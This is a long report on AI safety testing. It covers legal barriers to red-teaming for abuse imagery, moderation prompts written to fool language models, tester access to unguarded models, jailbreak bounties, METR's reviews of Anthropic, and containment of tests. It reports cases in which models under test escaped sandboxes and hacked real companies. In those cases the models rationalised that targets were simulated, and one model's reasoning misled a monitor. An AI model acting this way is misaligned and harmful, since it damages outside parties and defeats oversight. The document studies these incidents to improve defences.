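Developers of detection tools face the same difficulty. Thorn, a non-profit that builds tools to find this material, can't look at the images its classifier got wrong itself, so its engineers have to wait for feedback from partners who are authorised to store and review them. Thorn engineer David Rust-Smith told Mithani that this slows the work.

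Even a careful test with lawful prompts can produce an illegal image by accident. *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), from the industry group Tech Coalition, advises companies to agree on procedures and reporting routes before testing. Without a procedure, an engineer might post the image in the team's chat to ask what to do, and so distribute it. Deleting it at once may also be wrong, since the company may have a duty to report it and preserve the evidence. The Tech Coalition has produced a template for reporting such images in the United States. The template makes clear that the images came from a test and that there is no ordinary suspect or victim to look for.

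### What UK law now allows

The UK has tried to solve this with the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Section 111 lets the Secretary of State create a legal defence for people the government has authorised to test whether a technology can produce prohibited material. According to the law firm DWF's summary, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the Act became law on April 29, 2026, and its first provisions, including Section 111, took effect on June 29.

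However, the section only gives ministers the power to make regulations, and they do not appear to have made any by early December 2026. Until they do so and authorise a particular organisation, a company that generates an illegal image during a test has no more protection than it had before the Act.

The UK Home Office's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* (November 2025) explains how the scheme should work. Both Houses of Parliament would have to approve the regulations. Ministers could then authorise individual testers without going back to Parliament, and could attach conditions, charge fees, and suspend or withdraw authorisation. A tester who broke the conditions might face a fine under a new criminal offence. AISI expects the government to authorise only a small number of organisations, and is helping to design conditions that would prevent leaks and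 protect testers' wellbeing.

The scheme resembles the registration of laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens, because the law generally forbids possession but allows named institutions to do specific work under inspection. The defence could cover more than images. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, Hanson (2025) wrote that the government had widened it to include, for example, testing whether a model gives advice on grooming. The Act's list of offences also includes extreme pornography and intimate images of adults.

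The Act defines testing as finding out whether a technology was made, or could be used, to create prohibited material. This doesn't seem to cover generating illegal images to train a classifier that detects them, or checking how many such images a moderation system misses, so even an authorised company would probably still depend on outside bodies to build and check its detectors. The omission may be deliberate, because a training set would need thousands of images and a test might need only a few.

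The Act also creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying a tool made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. This offence was not yet in force in August 2026. The government's factsheet says it is aimed at offenders who adapt models for this purpose and will not criminalise AI developers. A safety tester might try to use the defence for acts done to prevent or investigate crime, but would have to prove it after being charged. Few companies would let their staff rely on that, so authorisation under section 111 will still matter.

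### The United States and the European Union

American law is less uniform about wholly artificial images. The Supreme Court struck down a ban on virtual child pornography in 2002. Congress then passed a narrower law, which covers images of fictional children only if they are legally obscene, according to Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?* Federal prosecutors have used the law against a man accused of generating such images with the image model Stable Diffusion. This distinction would make little difference in Britain, and *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) argues that an American ruling on the subject would fail there.

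A company can't plan its tests around the American exception because nobody knows in advance whether a model will produce an obscene image or one that resembles a real child. Mithani reported in September 2025 that no federal protection existed for testers. Arkansas had an exception for adversarial testing, but a state can't protect anyone from federal prosecution. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* found that legal risk was hindering red-teaming at mainstream AI companies.

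Riana Pfefferkorn, a co-author of that report, wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour, a law that protects testers who meet certain conditions. The main objection is that an offender could claim to be a tester. Pfefferkorn would therefore protect only people who work for a particular company or have a contract with it. This would help, but an offender could still get a contract from a company they control, so an official list of approved companies would be safer. The Justice Department could also promise not to prosecute good-faith testing, as it did for security research in 2022. That would be quicker, but a later administration could withdraw the promise.

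In January 2026 Pfefferkorn was still urging Congress to hold immediate hearings, according to Stanford HAI's *Riana Pfefferkorn* page. Congress has made more progress on a related problem. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill to limit the liability of companies that store this material for law enforcement, but Congress Docket's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025) lists it as held in the House since then. The bill would help with evidence but do little for people who need to test a model, so American testers are probably still exposed to legal risk.

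The EU leaves much of the question to its member states. Its 2011 directive on child sexual abuse requires them to punish production and possession "without right", and according to its preamble, this wording allows defences for scientific and similar purposes. A company may therefore need different legal advice in each country. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026), which examines German law, warns that developers, researchers and company representatives can all face legal risk when a model they provide generates illegal images. Measures such as content moderation can reduce that risk. A provider may therefore be blamed for weak safeguards while having no clear permission to test them.

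### What designated bodies do

In practice, both the United States and Britain concentrate the material in a few trusted organisations. Mithani describes the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) as the only US group with federal authorisation to handle it. The IWF has a similar role in Britain. The Decoder's *UK plans pre-release AI testing to prevent child abuse imagery* identifies it as one of the few bodies that may search for the material proactively, and the UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names it as a possible authorised tester.

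These bodies let a platform benefit from the material without holding it. The Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF Response to DSIT Consultation* (2026) describes how the foundation grades images and supplies datasets to technology companies. A designated body can also run a company's classifier on its own computers and return only the error rates, much as a reference laboratory tests a manufacturer's diagnostic kit against a dangerous virus. The body could break the errors down by image quality, apparent age and whether AI made the image, which would help engineers improve the classifier without seeing any of the images.

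Concentration also creates queues. In an earlier paper, Pfefferkorn predicted that platforms would report AI-generated and real images alike and let the authorities sort them out. The Stanford report later found that platforms were reporting images without systematically trying to say whether AI had made them. NCMEC and the police then have to work out which images show a child who needs rescuing. More authorised testers would produce more reports, so governments that encourage testing should also pay for people to review those reports.

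### Posts written to fool the moderator

A language model reads the policy and the post as one stream of text, so users can address the model in their posts, as in the cryptocurrency advertisement with a note telling models it was not spam. They can also post variations to see which ones stay up. Some will try to use the system against other people, for example by organising false reports.

The pipeline limits the damage from a manipulative post if its steps are independent. For example, a caption can't change whether a file matches a hash list. The language model should receive the post as clearly marked data, return one of a few permitted labels and have no tools, so that a post that manipulates it can cause nothing worse than a wrong label. A large disagreement between the classifier and the language model is a good reason to send a post to a human reviewer, and so is text that seems to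 be addressed to a machine. People who discuss AI sometimes write such text innocently, so a platform shouldn't remove a post just for containing it.

A reviewer who sees only the model's summary of a post will miss any deception that the model missed. Reviewers should be able to open the original whenever they doubt the summary, and the platform should give them the originals of a random sample of approved posts. Checking that sample is the best way to find tricks that the pipeline fails to detect.

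### What the reviewers see

In the example with a million posts, adding the language model only slightly reduced the number of bad posts that reviewers saw, from 950 to 855, while removing nearly all the harmless ones. The platform needs four reviewers instead of 42, but each reviewer's job is much worse. A reviewer who reads 500 posts a day would see about 230 bad ones, up from about 23.

The harm to human moderators can be severe. *The Guardian* reported in December 2024 that a psychiatrist had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 Facebook moderators in Kenya. They were suing the company, so they weren't a random sample, but the number is large enough to take seriously.

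Changing how material appears can help reviewers a little. *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* (Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, 2019) tested this on people reviewing real content. Greyscale images significantly reduced the emotional impact, but reviewers found fully blurred images difficult to work with. A platform can also turn the sound off by default and hash every image that a reviewer confirms, so that nobody has to judge the same one again.

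Limiting how many bad posts each person sees would probably be more effective, since a limit on total posts doesn't reduce the proportion that are bad. With a cap of 50 bad posts a day, the platform would need about 17 reviewers for the same queue. That is still far fewer than 42, and it would return some of the savings from automation to the people who do the work software can't. Reviewers should also be able to stop in the middle of a case without giving a reason or missing a target, and contractors need the same protection as employees.

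## Giving safety testers access to less restricted models

Moderation systems can mostly work with a provider's safeguards switched on, but safety testers often can't, because the safeguards hide what the testers are trying to measure.

Suppose two models each answer 10% of a list of dangerous questions. Model A can't answer the rest, while Model B could answer most of them but refuses. A tester with an ordinary account would give both models the same score, and the difference would appear only after somebody published a way to bypass Model B's refusals.

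### What each level of access shows

| What the tester gets | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The public version | Whether an ordinary user gets dangerous answers | Whether the model lacks an ability or is refusing to use it |
| The public version, with permission to attack it for weeks | How much work it takes to get past the safeguards | Abilities that the attacks didn't reach |
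| The model without its safety classifiers | How much protection the classifiers add | Abilities hidden behind the refusals the model learned in training |
| A "helpful-only" model, which has no refusals | What the model can do | How hard it would be for an outsider to get the same help |
| Internal records and interviews with staff | How the company uses and monitors its unreleased models | Whatever the company withholds |

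Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives a good example of how much of a model's capability the public version can hide. Anthropic publicly challenged people to get a model guarded by classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight, and those four took about 50 hours on average. Anthropic also scored the answers by how many important details they contained. The successful jailbreaks averaged 4.8 across the eight questions, while a helpful-only model averaged 7.0 and did better on seven of the eight.

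Someone who tested the guarded version for a day would probably have concluded that the model contained little information about chemical weapons. Even people who got past the classifiers saw only about 70% of the detail.

The true gap may be smaller than this. Contestants moved on as soon as they had a passing answer, and Anthropic based its scoring on details that the helpful-only model often gave, which favoured that model. The classifiers were also earlier versions that Anthropic never deployed. But the gap is unlikely to disappear completely.

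A test of the helpful-only model alone overstates what an attacker is likely to get. A provider deciding whether to release a model needs to know both what the model can do and how many hours of skilled work an attacker would need to gain access to that ability.

Testers can't answer every question by prompting a model, however few safeguards it has. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* studied the risk from AI agents that companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that the models write before they answer. This reasoning can help a tester judge whether a model couldn't do a task or didn't really try.

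### Who chooses the tester and who can publish

| Arrangement | Who chose the tester | What the tester got | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and UK government institutes testing GPT-5.4-Cyber, April 2026 | OpenAI gave them access | A model with looser limits on security work | OpenAI did not announce this |
| METR at Anthropic, under terms announced in October 2026 | Anthropic | Laptops, office space and internal tools | METR, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
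| Deloitte and SecureBio advising on weapons threats, 2025 | Anthropic | A request for expert advice | Anthropic, in its own report |
| Anthropic's bug bounty, 2025 | Anthropic set the rules | The guarded model, and a reward for breaking it | Anthropic published a summary |

The government institutes are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states that the two institutes would evaluate the model's cyber capabilities and safeguards. Government testers can compare a model's answers with intelligence that a private evaluator would never see. They may also be able to act on a bad result without publishing it. In June 2026, the US government showed with its export controls on Fable 5 that it could take a model off the market within hours. But if nobody publishes the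 results, the public can't tell whether a model passed or whether the institute had enough time to test it.

Private specialists are useful where a provider lacks expertise. A virologist can tell whether an answer about growing a virus would work, which most AI researchers can't do. SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture now work as evaluators for Anthropic, which is also in early discussions with Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

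A bug bounty can bring in people the provider has never heard of. Anthropic's bounty paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, depending on the jailbreak's quality. Anthropic also planned to use the bounty to check whether its monitoring detected people getting past the classifiers.

The top reward is equivalent to $520 an hour for someone who succeeds in 50 hours, but most people don't succeed. If bounty hunters did as well as the 339 people in the public challenge and each worked for 50 hours, they would average about $6 an hour. A bounty on these terms will therefore mostly attract people who are very confident or who enjoy the work. It also pays nothing for a weakness that affects only one kind of request.

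Providers can limit a bounty to vetted entrants. This makes sense for weapons questions, because a winner gets the answers. But vetting may exclude the people who would find the flaw. In an earlier study, Anthropic tested its classifiers against 405 invited red-teamers, and in an estimated 3,000 hours none of them found a universal jailbreak that gave answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. In the public challenge, four people got passing answers to all eight questions. The two exercises used different classifiers and standards of success, so this is only weak evidence for admitting more entrants.

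### Why providers hesitate

If a provider gives a tester access to a helpful-only model, keeping that model safe depends on the tester's security. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March 2026 and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried to reach internal data. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, and the stolen key worked only on public models. A key to a model without refusals would have been far more valuable to them.

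Testers can reduce this risk. METR (2026) says that only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its answers. Everyone at METR refers to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and each evaluation team works in its own private copy of the code. In 2025 Anthropic manually vetted the legitimacy and information security of the organisations it exempted from its classifiers. It also paid outside firms to watch for leaked keys, particularly on markets where criminals might sell keys from exempt organisations.

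Providers also worry about trade secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The risk of helping malicious actors is a good reason to restrict what testers publish. Commercial sensitivity is a weaker reason from the public's point of view, although a provider that expects to lose its secrets will let fewer testers in.

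People other than evaluators might also misuse a model without its usual checks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these chats ran without the classifiers for eleven months, until April 2026. A small team of vetted testers adds little risk compared with that many unfiltered chats.

Providers have given safety testers more access since 2025. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On October 15, 2026, it announced that it had begun giving METR staff access similar to an employee's. Six of them work in Anthropic's offices on its laptops. This keeps sensitive material inside the building, though it presumably also lets Anthropic see what they look at. OpenAI let one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI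 safety organisation, spend three weeks attacking the system that monitors its internal agents. METR's *Updates* page records that they found several new vulnerabilities.

### Testers without an invitation

All of these testers have the provider's permission. An independent researcher who jailbreaks a chatbot without it to test its safeguards will often break the terms of use, and could lose their account or face legal action. Some researchers will reasonably decide not to test, or not to report what they find, while criminals will keep jailbreaking chatbots anyway.

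A safe harbour would protect researchers who act in good faith. Providers could create most of it themselves by promising not to sue or ban anyone who follows published rules. The rules might require researchers to use only their own accounts, stop once they have shown that a flaw exists, report it privately within a week and delete the dangerous output. A company's promise doesn't bind prosecutors, so the government would have to make a similar promise.

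Attackers could still pose as researchers, but this is less of a problem if the protection depends on what people did rather than who they say they are. An attacker who uses a jailbreak for two months without reporting it has broken the rules, while one who reports it within a week has disclosed it to the provider, as the provider wanted.

The argument fails where a single answer could do great harm, because an attacker can report the flaw and still keep the answer. For detailed weapons questions, requiring researchers to register before they start would be better.

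A good safe harbour would help outside researchers test a model's safeguards, but they would still have only the public version, so they couldn't test what the model can do without those safeguards.

A researcher who finds a flaw then has to tell the right people. If a shared reporting desk had sent the finding behind the Fable 5 export controls to all the large providers at once, each could have checked its own models that week. The government would also have had a better idea of whether the problem was limited to Anthropic.

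The desk would need a standard form, a contact at each provider and a date after which the researcher can publish. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it could often fix a weakness within one to ten days by adjusting its classifiers, but that a fundamental one might take weeks or months. A 30-day deadline, with extensions for hard cases, would probably suit most flaws. The biggest drawback is that a collection of unfixed jailbreaks would attract thieves. The desk could hold only a short description of each flaw and have the researcher send the working jailbreak directly to the providers.

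### METR's autumn 2026 reviews

METR's recent work at Anthropic is an unusually well-documented case of an outside organization using a provider's internal data. METR studied misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evaluators who study dangerous content would need similar terms of access.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report for the October review. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they described its report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they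 thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR published a larger study on November 5, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the study for eleven weeks, and it included around fifteen interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times that rate.

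Internal access clearly helped METR. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. The central estimate in the private version of that report was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but concluded that they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

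However, readers can't check much of this themselves. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic withheld it because it believed the material could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

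Redactions aren't always this serious. METR also removed material from its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, including some longer extracts of the model's reasoning. Sato, a METR staff member, publicly listed the redactions and said that none had affected the conclusions.

Anthropic also limited what METR could investigate. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and halfway through it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models. METR therefore had unusually good access to the company's records but less access to the newest models than an ordinary Anthropic employee.

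The terms announced in October are better. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave up its veto and can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture. METR can also comment publicly on whether a redaction was justified. In the November study, Anthropic could still redact any non-public information, probably because METR had started the work in August, before the new terms were announced. A company could stretch "model architecture" to cover much of what Anthropic removed from that study, so the next assessment will show how much has changed.

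### Choosing one's own examiner

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR isn't a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place in large banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners.

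Money is less of a problem than it might be because METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it makes significant free use of their models. During the autumn study, METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

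There is good evidence that METR will criticise Anthropic anyway. METR (2026) argued in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR kept its original review available alongside a version that took account of Anthropic's planned corrections. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access, so the criticism doesn't seem to have hurt METR.

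But in that review and both autumn reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR agreed with the company that the risk was low. The risk may simply have been low, but we haven't yet seen what happens when METR thinks Anthropic's overall conclusion is wrong, especially if a valuable model is waiting for release.

A provider's choice of evaluator can bias the result even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five evaluators would each estimate a model's risk correctly on average, with independent, normally distributed errors that have equal standard deviations. If the provider could tell in advance which evaluator would give the lowest estimate and hired that one, the published figure would on average be about 1.16 standard deviations too low. Choosing among the five at random would remove this bias. Anthropic's standards for evaluators, which include expertise and holding no equity in the company,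 don't address it.

The life sciences have a better system, because pathogen laboratories and DNA suppliers don't choose their own inspectors. An AI provider could similarly fund a pool of qualified evaluators and let a government institute assign them. It could also promise not to withdraw access before an assessment ends, and let the evaluator publish a list of the requests the provider declined.

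In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that outside scientists can reach their own conclusions. Cotra, who works with METR, argues that this would show which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies. The argument is persuasive for most safety research, but evaluators can't publish a working jailbreak or a good answer to a weapons question. They can still publish their methods, their scores and the hours they spent. A second evaluator, chosen by someone other than the provider, could then examine the unpublished evidence and publish whether it reached the same conclusion.

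## Containing tests and their results

A well-meaning evaluator using an approved model can still cause harm by accident. In 2026, several AI companies found that models under test had broken into the computers of organisations unconnected to the tests. Biologists have planned for accidents by honest workers for decades, so their laboratories are a sensible place to look for precautions.

### Biosafety levels and laboratory accidents

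At level 1, the lowest of the four biosafety levels, students can handle baker's yeast on an open bench. Level 2 restricts who can enter and adds ventilated cabinets for work that might splash or spray. Level 3 is for germs that spread through the air, such as tuberculosis, and the room draws air inward so that it doesn't drift into the corridor. At level 4, which covers viruses such as Ebola, staff typically wear sealed suits with their own air supply. Each level keeps the precautions of the one below, so a single failure, such as a torn glove, shouldn't be enough to start an outbreak.

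In *Monitoring Select Agent Theft, Loss and Release Reports in the United States*, Henkel, Miller and Weyant (2012) counted 727 reports of theft, loss or release between 2004 and 2010, about two a week, from laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. Eleven workers caught infections. The government had cleared these people to do the work, so vetting alone doesn't prevent accidents. The count is a poor measure of safety, though, because a laboratory that reports every accident looks worse than one that hides them.

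*A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the research institute GovAI, describes laboratory accidents as frequent but usually less severe than deliberate misuse. Some accidents are severe enough to justify expensive precautions. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer in Birmingham, died of smallpox after working in the same building as a smallpox laboratory. GovAI wants a central registry of accidents and near misses in AI-assisted biology, and rules for when an automated laboratory must halt an experiment so that a person can review it. An American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have government agencies set hazard levels for AI models, based partly on biosafety levels.

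Unlike a virus in a freezer, an AI agent that can't finish its task may search for another way to do it, and a more capable agent will find more of them. The precautions for an AI test therefore have to depend on what the model can do as well as on how dangerous the content is. Four of Anthropic's models caused real damage while working on exercises that looked harmless because the companies and secrets in them were made up.

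### What happened in Anthropic's tests

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for similar cases. It described the first three in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and found a fourth in August.

All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden text. Irregular, the security company where most of Linder's co-authors work, built the environments. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. Anthropic hadn't told the models which systems they could attack, and it had switched off the usual cybersecurity safeguards to measure what the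 models could do.

| Model | What it did to outsiders | How it responded to signs that they were real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target, took data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and carried on |
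| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into a company unrelated to the exercise | Stopped once it realised the target was real |

In July, Anthropic judged these incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It withdrew that judgment in its September assessment because it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now identified two faults in the models: biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue) and recklessness (being willing to do harm to complete a narrow task).

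The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic reran the model from points in the original transcript, edited to make it clearer that the internet was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the exercise.

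The result that looks most encouraging in the table may have been luck. The internal research model stopped its attack, but when Anthropic reran it, the model continued the attack most of the time.

Both of Anthropic's explanations are probably right, since the models caused the harm through an open connection. For someone planning a test, the connection is the more urgent problem because it can be fixed this week. Newer models behave better. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But 30% is still too high for a test whose safety depends on the model behaving well.

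Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and found six that led to break-ins, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a company that did 10,000 runs a month would cause about five break-ins a year. The search missed the fourth incident, which took place in January. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

Nobody noticed this at the time. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so someone checking twice a day would have had a fair chance of seeing that something was wrong. The two victims Anthropic could initially reach hadn't noticed either.

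### Incidents at other organisations

Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN covered Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express covered Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

OpenAI's incident with Hugging Face is more worrying than Anthropic's in one respect, because OpenAI had tried to seal the environment. Its models found a previously unknown flaw and got out through a shared service that supplied software to the tests. Checking that internet access was switched off would not have prevented this.

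The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access, and Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both took actions online that it had not authorised. According to OpenAI, the institute said a possible cause was that it had not explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet. Testers who need a live connection should therefore write down what it is for.

### OpenAI's September pause

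After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused some training for two weeks and redesigned its network controls so that one compromised part would not be enough to reach the internet. It also told staff to pause a run if they couldn't confirm within 30 minutes that an urgent alert was a false alarm.

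The new system failed on September 20. An agent was practising research on a stored copy of the web when it found a gap in the network filter and sent questions to a public chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the agent kept running for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Under the August rule, it should have stopped about two hours earlier.

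OpenAI had written a safety case, a structured argument that the work was safe. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the safety case was based on the assumptions that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The model could in fact reach the internet, and although monitoring caught it doing so, detection did little good while nobody stopped the run.

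OpenAI halted that run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. The pause lasted from September 20 to October 1, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI used the pause to add blocks at two independent layers of the network.

OpenAI now runs its frontier training offline behind three barriers. A sandbox limits what the model can touch, a virtual machine separates the work from the computer underneath, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. The company has its strongest models attack these barriers continually. *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists what they found, including escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. A small testing firm with one barrier should assume that a strong model could get through it.

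OpenAI also built a central stop system, which it describes in *Control Room*. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It cuts off the model itself, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into the experiment. If the stop system breaks down, the models stop too.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. If that proportion held for an outside evaluator who spends $10,000 on running a model, monitoring would cost another $2,000, which seems a reasonable price for avoiding an attack on a third party. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company expects to pause again as new issues emerge.

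### A checklist for the test environment

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to a set of practices. The checklist below draws on those practices and on what went wrong at OpenAI.

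| Precaution | What the tester does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Check the network before every run | Try to reach the internet from inside the environment, and don't start if anything answers | Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about the connection |
| Keep live credentials out | Use invented passwords, and hold the key to the model's own service outside the environment | An OpenAI model published a researcher's real access token |
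| Set limits as instructions | List the permitted targets and actions | Claude models treated real companies as part of the exercise |
| Let the model finish or give up | Confirm that the task is solvable, and provide a way to abort it | Opus 4.6 attacked outsiders when it couldn't abort |
| Install an independent stop control | Cut off the model from outside the test program, and time a practice stop | OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed |
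| Name the person watching | Write down who can stop the run on each shift | Anthropic's runs lasted up to 34 hours |
| Destroy dangerous outputs | Wipe the test machines and delete working attack tools by an agreed date | An attack tool also works outside the test |

Anthropic recommends stating a limit as "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". If someone has left the connection open, the second sentence is false and gives the model a reason to think a real website is fake, but the first is still a valid instruction. Some models also respond well to being told what they may attack. Opus 4.7 went ahead with an attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that it was unauthorised.

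Before a long series of tests, Anthropic wants evaluators to have the model look for weaknesses in its own sandbox. They should do this offline, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox, and tell the model to stop and report if it escapes.

The person watching can't read 34 hours of output as it appears, so software has to do most of the monitoring. But a monitor that relies on the model's own reasoning can be misled by it. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the old transcripts, one that reviewed the models' reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's argument that everything was simulated was so persuasive. Anthropic's new live monitors, which block actions before they happen, caught this kind of behaviour reliably. Testers should also have a crude rule that requires no judgement, such as ending the run if any traffic goes to an address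 that isn't on the list.

Destroying every output of a test can prevent the tester from discovering an incident later. Anthropic discovered the January incident in August only because it still had the transcripts. The tester should therefore delete the working tools and any stolen data but keep a locked copy of the transcript.

Isolation can make tests less realistic. A human attacker can look things up, so a model in a sealed environment may appear less dangerous than it is. Giving the model a stored copy of the web solves part of the problem. For tests that need a live connection, Anthropic plans to work out with the evaluator whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes beyond its limits. If they can't, it is better to accept a slightly unrealistic score than to risk a real attack.

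Some tests need only a few of the precautions in the table. If a weak model is trying to talk a bank's chatbot into revealing an invented customer's balance, the test needs only a copy of the chatbot made for testing and someone who can switch it off. Testing an agent that can write working exploits requires every precaution, even if its targets are fictional.

### Who should see the results

Even a perfectly contained test can produce dangerous results, such as a working exploit or a good answer to a question about weapons. A thief who copies these results benefits from the evaluator's work without needing access to the model.

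Transcripts are the most useful record of a test and often the most sensitive. They can contain attack tools and victims' data as well as the model's reasoning. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript with light redactions so that others could study it, but withheld the rest to protect the organisations involved. It gave METR much wider access for an independent investigation. This is a good pattern for other tests. The evaluator and the provider's security staff see everything, an independent reviewer can check the record, and the public gets a redacted version if one can be made safe.

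Test questions need protection even when they are harmless, because a developer could train a model on them and make the test worthless. The evaluator should give the provider a score for each category and a few examples of failures, and keep the remaining questions private. Dangerous questions could also reveal which step of a project is hard. Only the people who write, run or review the test need to see the dangerous questions.

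A collection of successful attacks should go to the people who can fix the weaknesses. A fix doesn't make the collection safe to publish, because an attack that no longer works on one company's model may still work on another's.

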